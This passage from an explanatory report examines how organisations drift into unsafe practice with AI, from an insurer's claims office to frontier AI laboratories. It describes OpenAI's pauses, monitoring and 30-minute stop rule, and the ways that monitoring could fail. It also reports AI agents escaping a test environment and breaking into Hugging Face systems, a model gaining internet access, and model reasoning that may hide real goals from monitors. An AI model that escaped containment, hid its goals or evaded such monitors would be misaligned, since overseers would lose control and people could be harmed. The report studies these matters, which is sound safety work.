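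The IT team could get that feedback before any customer is affected. It could run the new version alongside the old one on a single day's 600 claims, without using the new version's decisions, and list the disagreements by clause. Six refusals based on the same sentence would be easy to recognise as one fault. The comparison would miss the fault if the old version had misread the clause too, because the two versions would agree. To catch errors that both versions share, the office could have people decide some claims without seeing the assistant's proposal, and send the results of appeals to the quality team.

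The reviewers are already at their limit of 60 a day. To keep large claims from going unchecked, managers must not raise the target without adding reviewers or changing what they review.

### The Cabinet Office's hidden risks

Few offices employ safety engineers, and some will want an easier way to start. In June 2025 a team in the UK Cabinet Office published a free one, Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025). The team had built Assist, a generative AI tool for government press and communications staff, which it piloted in November 2023 and later extended to more than 200 organisations. By hidden risks it means the unintended results of well-meant use, which go unnoticed until they have grown into an obvious problem. It sorts them into six categories, shown here with examples from the claims office:

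| Category | Where the risk comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | People use inaccurate or mediocre output | A handler has no time to compare the summary with the policy |
| Task-tool mismatch | People use the tool for something it does badly | Handlers ask the assistant whether a photograph is genuine |
| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | People react to the tool, or to what its arrival seems to mean | Staff conclude that speed now matters more than accuracy |
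| Workflow and organisational challenges | The tool adds work or changes how people work | Large claims reach the reviewers faster than they can check them |
| Ethics | The tool's use threatens rights or standards | Wrong refusals fall mostly on older customers |
| Human connection and technological overreliance | The tool replaces people who are still needed | A customer cannot find anyone able to explain a refusal |

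In the toolkit's recruitment example, an employer gives an imaginary manager called Sarah an AI tool for sifting job applications. Training is optional, but managers must check the tool's scores before choosing whom to interview. Sarah reads each score and the reason given for it, finds them plausible and changes nothing. She trusts the tool partly because her employer provided it, and she does not ask for a second assessor.

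The harm may be small if one manager does this, but if every manager does and the tool is biased, the whole organisation discriminates even though each manager has completed the required check. A less biased tool would prevent this discrimination, so the example does not fully meet the test for an organisational failure. But the employer also contributed by making the training optional and by counting it as an independent check when managers read the tool's own reasons.

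To use the toolkit, an organisation gathers people with different jobs, lists everything that might go wrong, ranks the list, then assigns and reviews safeguards. The Assist team interviewed users and read random samples of anonymised prompts. For each common use, it asked what could happen if many more people did the same. It identified more than 100 risks and prioritised 33. Each member took charge of one category, and the team met for 45 minutes every fortnight to compare what they had noticed.

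The Assist team began with thought experiments because there were few past cases of AI going wrong at work to learn from. In one, Marco becomes exhausted after AI takes over the easy tasks that used to break up his day. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of an American workshop, reports a similar real case. The psychologist Cristina Banks described a call centre that automated its simpler calls, leaving workers with only demanding ones, and their stress and anxiety rose. A thought experiment can therefore identify a real risk, but it can't show how common the risk is. The team ranked its list by how likely and severe it expected each item to be, and revised the ranking as it went along.

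The toolkit reports no measured effect on errors or harm. The results in its companion guide, Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025), concern uptake, training and attitudes. Completion of AI training rose by 180%, and users' confidence in using AI at work improved by 23%. The team also "de-risked" more than 50 uses of Assist by putting safeguards in place, but this doesn't show that the safeguards worked. Uptake is unclear too, because the guide gives an adoption rate of 70% in one place and says elsewhere that over 50% of government communicators had used the tool.

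The rise in confidence is hard to interpret, because a confident user may be better at spotting mistakes or may check less. The toolkit is a sensible list of questions, but nobody has measured its benefit. With more than 200 organisations, the team could have done so by introducing some safeguards in half of them first and counting the errors in a sample of documents from each half.

### Measures an organisation could track

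An analysis made before a tool arrives goes out of date as people adapt to it. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), two researchers at the Technical University of Munich propose numbers that an organisation could follow afterwards, including the time spent on each review, the rate of overrides and the reporting of near misses. Theirs is a perspective article with no new data, so it offers reasons for choosing these measures but no evidence that they predict failures. Each can also mislead:

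| Measure | What it may reveal | How it can mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Human review rate | Decisions that nobody looks at | Staff can approve without reading |
| Cases per reviewer | Reviewers with too little time | An average hides bad days, and managers can lower it by exempting more cases |
| Override rate | Reviewers who never disagree with the AI | Staff can meet a quota with trivial changes |
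| Reported near misses | Weaknesses that have not yet done harm | Reports may fall because people have stopped making them |
| Performance with the tool off | Whether people could cope without it | Staff can prepare for an announced drill on a quiet day |

The override rate is particularly hard to interpret. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and the handlers override 20. If they override the 20 wrong ones, every final decision is correct. If they override 20 good ones and accept the 20 wrong ones, 40 decisions are wrong, but the override rate is still 2%. A higher rate is not necessarily better. Government Communications cite research on judges reviewing an algorithm's bail recommendations, in which 90% of the overrides increased bias. Kasneci and Kasneci note that approvals are similarly ambiguous, since proposals may go through unchanged because the AI is good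 or because nobody really checked them.

Planted errors, like the false references a firm could put into its drafts, can help separate the two explanations, and Kasneci and Kasneci include them among their measures. The claims office could put wrong proposals into the reviewers' queue, then stop any they missed from reaching customers. But a small test gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewers catch 14 out of 20, the observed rate is 70%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. With 140 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 63% to 76%, but the planted cases take more than three full days of the reviewers' time. The errors also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch invented typing mistakes may still miss a misread clause.

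Tying measures to rewards does the most damage to near-miss reporting. At the National Academies workshop, Banks pointed out that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. Recording alone can also distort behaviour. Tara Behrend, who studies work and technology, described students on an AI-based surgical course who were so afraid of having their mistakes recorded that they performed unnaturally, which made the training less effective. An insurer would learn more from near misses if it kept them out of handlers' scores, but it would also need to convince the handlers that it had done so.

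Testing people without the tool is less risky in an office than in a hospital. Handlers could decide a batch of closed claims unaided without affecting any customer. Their scores would probably overstate how well they would do on a normal day, when they also have phone calls and a daily target. The marker also needs correct answers to compare with, and the office's original decisions can't be used if the assistant proposed them.

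These numbers are all general, so they can stay steady while a particular danger grows. Chemical companies often count leaks, but Leveson thinks these counts would not have revealed the rising risk before the major accidents of recent decades. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015), she proposed measures specific to each system. An analyst lists the assumptions that the system's safety depends on, and someone then checks whether they still hold. At Moerdijk, one assumption was that the catalyst still had the composition scientists had tested.

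The claims office could write down three conditions: reviewers receive no more than 60 large claims a day, handlers use the version of the model that the office tested, and handlers open the policy before they sign. The first two are easy to check automatically. The third is easy to fake, because the computer can record that a handler opened the policy but not whether they read it. Checking these conditions would have alerted the insurer to the untested update on the first morning, whereas the monthly score would not have shown it.

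### How far practice has got

Organisations with long experience of managing danger have only recently begun to include AI in that work. At the National Academies workshop session in June 2024, one panel had three speakers, from medicine, occupational health and a company that works on nuclear and biological safety. All three said they were in the earliest stages of adding AI to their existing systems for managing risk. They mentioned new committees and policies but gave no results.

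Two years later, audits of organisational safety were still uncommon in AI. Companies test their models far more often than they examine how an organisation finds a problem, who hears about it and whether that person can act. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that official rules have encouraged this, because under them each company assesses the part it makes or uses. If harm comes from how the parts interact, each company may reduce a hazard in its own part without reducing the harm.

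The essay compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. Attention to the broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other decaying infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Better levees were presumably worth having, but someone who examined only the levees would have had no reason to ask about public services. The essay recommends that policymakers start by mapping the people, organisations and technology involved in a harm, which is close to the second step of STPA.

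Some early work has tried to bring the two fields together. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument for an advanced AI system and concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured analysis may miss.

### Cost, judgement and evidence

A full STPA analysis takes trained people. Thomas (2024) told newcomers at a tutorial that they would need practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Leveson says comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard methods, particularly once a team has experience, but that nobody has properly compared its cost with that of the chemical industry's usual method. An insurer could start with the few people who can change hundreds of decisions in a day, rather than analyse everything at once. In the claims office, these are the managers who set targets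 and the IT team.

The result also depends on who does the analysis. If the analyst leaves the model's supplier out of the drawing, nobody will ask why its release notes did not mention the clause. Beginners can also run out of ideas in the fourth step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal structure for people who "may get stuck" and a way to look for gaps in what they have written. These help an analyst work through a drawing but don't reveal what is missing from it. To find omissions, two groups could draw the office separately and compare the results, and at least one group should include somebody who handles appeals.

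STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each danger is, so a manager with a limited budget does not know which to address first. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, propose adjusting the usual estimate of risk by a score for how well the technology, the people and the organisation fit together. A score below 1 would lower the estimate, and a score above 1, up to a maximum of 2, would raise it. They try the idea on a station that supplies ships with liquid hydrogen, where an AI system warns operators if a leak may soon become flammable.

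The score at least includes the organisation in the calculation. But it rests partly on judgements about matters such as trust and safety culture, so two assessors could easily disagree. The scale also looks too narrow if the score works as a simple multiplier. In the claims office, an update that runs on every desk for 20 days leads to 120 wrong refusals. With the same model and handlers, an update that the office limits to four desks and reverses after five days leads to three, a fortyfold difference.

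The most serious gap is in the evidence that these methods prevent harm. Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons exist, and describes the best one, at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team examined part of it with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts consider what would happen if conditions such as flow departed from the design. The team listed 436 actions but missed that a gas supply valve needed to close when another unit shut down. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which did not know about the fire, then applied STPA to the original design information. It found the flaw with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

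The result is impressive for one plant, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The plant had already had an accident that the HAZOP team failed to foresee, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA. A fair comparison would include plants where HAZOP had found the important flaws, to see whether STPA found them too. Leveson is also defending a method she invented, although she is open about how little it has been tested.

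Disasters are too rare for a study to compare their numbers in offices with and without STPA, but a smaller trial is possible. An insurer with twenty similar offices could apply STPA in ten of them, chosen at random. Some months later, it could give all twenty a test version of the assistant set up to misread one clause, and hold back every decision from customers. It could then count how many days each office took to notice the error and how many wrong refusals the office would have sent out by then.

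## Whether AI developers are drifting, and how that could become catastrophic

Researchers have started to ask whether the companies that build the most advanced AI models are drifting as NASA did before *Challenger*, and how bad the result could be. People and AI systems share the work in these companies too, and a failure at one could affect far more people than a failure in an insurer's claims office. Because there are only a handful of these companies, nobody can test a safety method on them the way an insurer can test one in ten of its twenty offices.

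### Four conditions from earlier disasters

Barkett and colleagues compare AI laboratories with the organisations behind *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. In both crashes, a flight-control program acted on faulty sensor data and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had given the program more control over the aircraft step by step, and had judged each step acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

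Barkett and colleagues find four conditions in these cases and argue that AI laboratories now show all four. Under *production pressure*, people who urge caution have to prove that going ahead is dangerous. *False assurance from prior success* means treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. *Structural secrecy* is Vaughan's term for how dividing up work can hide a problem. The fourth condition is the *erosion of independent oversight*.

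All three cases ended badly, so they can't show how common the four conditions are in organisations that never had a disaster. The more common they are there, the less we learn from finding them at an AI laboratory. Suppose every organisation that had a disaster showed all four conditions, but so did 90% of those that didn't. Finding them at a laboratory should then multiply our estimate of the odds of a disaster by only about 1.1 (1/0.9). If only 20% of the organisations without a disaster showed them, we should multiply it by 5. Nobody knows the real figure, but it may well be high, because competition and division of labour are so common.

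Barkett and colleagues point to production pressure from the race among a few laboratories and the rivalry between the United States and China, but much of the work they cite is theoretical. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) offers more direct evidence. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival laboratories. Meanwhile, demand for Astra, a model OpenAI had just launched, was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A leader who wants rivals to slow down too is presumably worried about losing ground by slowing down alone. This is good evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI compromised safety as a result.

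The evidence for false assurance is that laboratories treat good test results and uneventful releases as reasons to trust the next model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a related weakness in Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 of Anthropic's own staff, because the model scored too high on most of the tests for them to be informative. A survey that small is weak evidence, and colleagues may well share the same blind spots. But Anthropic did not take the high scores as reassurance, so this is not quite the mistake that Barkett and colleagues describe.

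For structural secrecy, they cite safety researchers who left laboratories and said publicly that products were taking priority. People who leave in protest are more likely to speak out than people who stay, so their accounts are a one-sided sample. And if leaders heard these warnings and disagreed, secrecy was not the problem. OpenAI provided more useful evidence in August 2026, when it admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. A manager who knew only that OpenAI monitored its models would have thought the monitoring covered more than it did.

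Barkett and colleagues object that the companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* supports this objection, since an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. But "erosion" implies that oversight was once stronger. The aviation regulator had real authority and delegated it to Boeing, whereas outside oversight of AI started from almost nothing and has been growing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

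Barkett and colleagues accept that the departures, the policy changes and the gaps in testing would also fit a company that was learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from drift, they propose checking whether a company revises its safety policies in response to new safety information or loosens them in response to competitors. Timing alone would not settle this, because if a rival launches something every three weeks, two-thirds of all revisions will fall within two weeks after a launch by chance. Researchers would have to rate how strict each revision was without knowing its date, then check whether the looser ones cluster after launches.

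### Similar lessons without the existential risk

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on many of the same disasters. AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model distinguishes positive cases from negative ones, and Epic's first sepsis model scored 0.63 on it. Like Leveson, Kroll and colleagues separate reliability from safety, and they argue that a high AUC is evidence only of reliability.

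They list six lessons the technology industry has failed to learn. Organisations underestimate risk, reward the wrong things, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to whoever operates the machine. Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the suppression of bad news. When a stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, its risk department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off a run, and it collapsed.

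Both groups hold that an organisation can complete every safety procedure and still fail. Both want people who object to have real power over decisions, and both recommend reporting systems that protect those who reveal a hazard. They differ about what people inside the organisation know. Barkett and colleagues describe drift as invisible to those caught up in it, which would mean that a laboratory mainly needs outsiders who can see what its staff cannot. Kroll and colleagues say that people knew about the hazards before past disasters and did not act, which would mean that a laboratory mainly needs to give more authority to the staff who already know. The cases of the O-ring engineers and the Robodebt officials suggest that insiders sometimes miss a hazard and sometimes know about it.

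The larger disagreement is about the stakes. Barkett and colleagues warn that an AI failure might be too severe to recover from. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from hypothetical future systems, because it draws attention away from people whom existing systems are harming. They also deny that AI is so new that engineers must reinvent safety for it.

Their objection is mostly about where attention should go, and does not show that a catastrophe is impossible. Their own theory that harm arises from interactions between components sets no upper limit on the harm. But Barkett and colleagues do not show how an ordinary organisational failure would become irrecoverable. A reader can accept what the two papers say about organisations without accepting either view of extinction.

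### Routes from a failing organisation to a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, try to fill that gap. They distinguish three final outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their own future. They divide each route to these outcomes into steps and insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. They do not estimate probabilities.

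The table applies this approach to three routes that start with organisations. A step is "observed" if someone has recorded it happening, "inferred" if it follows plausibly from existing evidence, and "conjectured" if there is no direct evidence for it.

| Route | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous system passes every procedure | A model gets past a company's safeguards during testing (observed) | The company approves such a model for release or for its own work (inferred) | The model does harm that people can neither stop nor recover from (conjectured) |
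| Harms accumulate | AI increases the volume of work faster than people can check it (observed at a software company) | Public bodies facing a similar increase stop working properly (inferred) | So many fail that a society can no longer govern itself (conjectured) |
| Institutions lose the ability to correct errors | People hand over work and decisions to AI (observed) | They lose the skill or authority to overrule it (inferred, from weak evidence) | No realistic way to take back control remains (conjectured) |

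The first route has the best-documented start. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better containment would have prevented this, so it is mainly an example of a failed safeguard rather than of sound work combining badly. But checking the finished product would not have caught the problem, because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model.

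The end of that route would require agents far more capable than those of early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small operations without their company's permission, but could not have made those operations very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

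*Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the second route, in which widespread use of AI increases the speed, scale and opacity of what institutions do. This could happen without a rogue model or new capabilities. Suppose a planning office that normally receives 50 objections a month starts receiving 500 because residents are writing them with AI, and all of them are relevant and well argued. The total would paralyse the office even though each resident and assistant had done good work, and better assistants would not reduce the harm. This would fully count as an organisational failure. But the paper proposes this as a mechanism, and a society that cannot govern itself is a far larger failure than one paralysed office.

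Sienicki and Sienicki describe the third route as gradual and say it may not involve any disaster. They stress that delegation alone does not lead to a permanent loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The evidence that people lose skills is also thin, as the colonoscopy studies show.

If a route to catastrophe has four steps, and each has an even chance of following the one before, the chance of all four happening is 1 in 16, or about 6%. Blocking any one step closes that route. But there are several routes, and a shared weakness can make several steps more likely at once. For example, if every institution relies on the same company's model, one fault could cause the harm and also prevent people from repairing it.

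### How much work Anthropic has handed over

The start of the third route is easiest to see at Anthropic. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. In a September post, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge the work in the same ways as the model that did it.

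Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap, G = C_AI − C_control, between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, limit and stop them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is only a way of thinking. It helps in interpreting Anthropic's figures, which give some information about C_AI but almost none about C_control. They do not show how many of Claude's changes a person read properly, how often staff overruled it, or whether staff could continue without it. The 90% figure is more worrying if reviewers at Anthropic are as overloaded as those at the software company.

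The figures also show how quickly a safety argument can go out of date. Anthropic's February safety argument for Opus 4.6 depended on the claim that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. That claim covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so the later figures do not refute it. But by August, Claude was leading about a quarter of the research, and anyone still relying on that argument would have been using an outdated test.

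### OpenAI's pauses and new reviews

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical.

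OpenAI also widened its monitoring and introduced a rule for stopping work. Automated systems examine what a model does and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something suspicious. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

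A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then said it was cutting off internet access for frontier model training (Campbell, 2026). In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. The company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

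The 35 seconds matter less than the time before anyone gives the order. Under the August rule, up to an hour, about 100 times as long, could pass between the first suspicion and a decision to pause. That hour starts only when the monitoring flags something. Part of the monitoring checks the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals. OpenAI told the magazine that it designs its training to make such concealment less likely.

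These controls can detect a misbehaving model but were not designed to detect drift in the company. If most alerts turn out to be false, staff may start to dismiss them within a minute, as people do with hospital alarms, or a manager may raise the threshold to recover some of the 20%. Each change would look sensible, and the monitoring would still be running. To notice the drift, someone would have to track how long staff spend on each alert and how often anyone changes the threshold.

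OpenAI has also changed what its staff must show before they continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents for every major reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable, though OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar, because it puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to proceed. They also want whoever can stop a release to be independent of the people under pressure to make it.

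Kroll and colleagues would probably be more cautious. They warn that safety documents can become rituals, and that hardly anyone has tested whether the documents reduce harm. It would help to count how many runs the new reviews had delayed or changed. If there were none after a year, either all the runs were safe or the reviews were a formality, and OpenAI would need to find out which.

### Assessors inside the companies

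Both companies have also given outsiders internal access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Some evidence suggests that such access works. One person whom METR had earlier sent to test part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security for three weeks found several new weaknesses.

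In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the statements that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | An important limit |
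|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of this kind, including what existing tests missed | The first phase covers a single run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
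| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements fall short of this, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers said the same. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

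These arrangements should be good at finding faults in tests and monitors, but they are less suited to finding drift. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, while the changes at NASA and Alaska Airlines took years. Apollo's limit on quoting employees also matters, because outsiders often learn through conversation that practice has departed from procedure, as happened with the copied hospital wristbands. Apollo can at least say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

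The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would make slow changes easier to see, but it would also give assessors more time to become friendly with the companies they assess, as the aviation regulator did with Boeing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the assessments may achieve little if their findings don't influence the company's decisions. By early December 2026, the four organisations at OpenAI had only just begun, so nobody could yet say whether their findings had any influence.

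### Reasons to doubt that the laboratories are drifting

The pauses are evidence that AI developers are not simply drifting. OpenAI accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research, and it stopped work that competitors could continue. However, both pauses followed incidents. NASA also grounded the shuttle for a cracked fuel duct but kept flying it with eroded O-rings, so a company may respond well to obvious problems and still tolerate less obvious warnings.

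OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a better test, because the warning concerned what the model could do rather than harm it had done. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have critical hacking ability and immediately required more monitoring. By 11 September Astra was on the market. We can't tell from the dates alone whether five weeks was enough to make it safe or competition hurried the work.

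Companies can also set themselves binding rules in advance. Kroll and colleagues describe how companies that run large websites use an *error budget*, an agreed amount of failure. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, engineers can delay new features, and an executive who overrules them has to explain the decision afterwards. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar, because staff do not have to win an argument about costs before they pause a run. But Kroll and colleagues point out that companies keep to their error budgets because downtime also hurts the business. They think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure must come from outside, for example from regulation.

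AI may help an organisation notice what no single department can see. OpenAI's first layer of monitoring checks every word or fragment that a covered model produces, which no human team could do. In northern Iraq, a program that compared every unit's orders might have caught the helicopters' exemption from waiting for the sweep. This use of AI is plausible, but no laboratory has published a test of it. It would work less well if the monitoring model tended to miss the same things as the models it monitored.

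Public reporting can interrupt drift by letting outsiders question a company's reasoning while there is still time to change it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research, then published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the text. It made both versions public and listed the differences. At NASA, the packages of charts for reviews shrank without this kind of outside audience.

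But the companies have agreed to much of this scrutiny voluntarily, and they set some of its terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI chose the four areas it wants outsiders to examine and asked for time to fix problems before publication. Time for repairs is reasonable when a report describes a security hole. The choice of areas is more concerning, because a company is least likely to suggest inspecting something it has come to regard as normal. METR's report on the four companies has less of this problem, since METR had more editorial independence than in its earlier work with them. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which would let outsiders compare the same companies at two dates.
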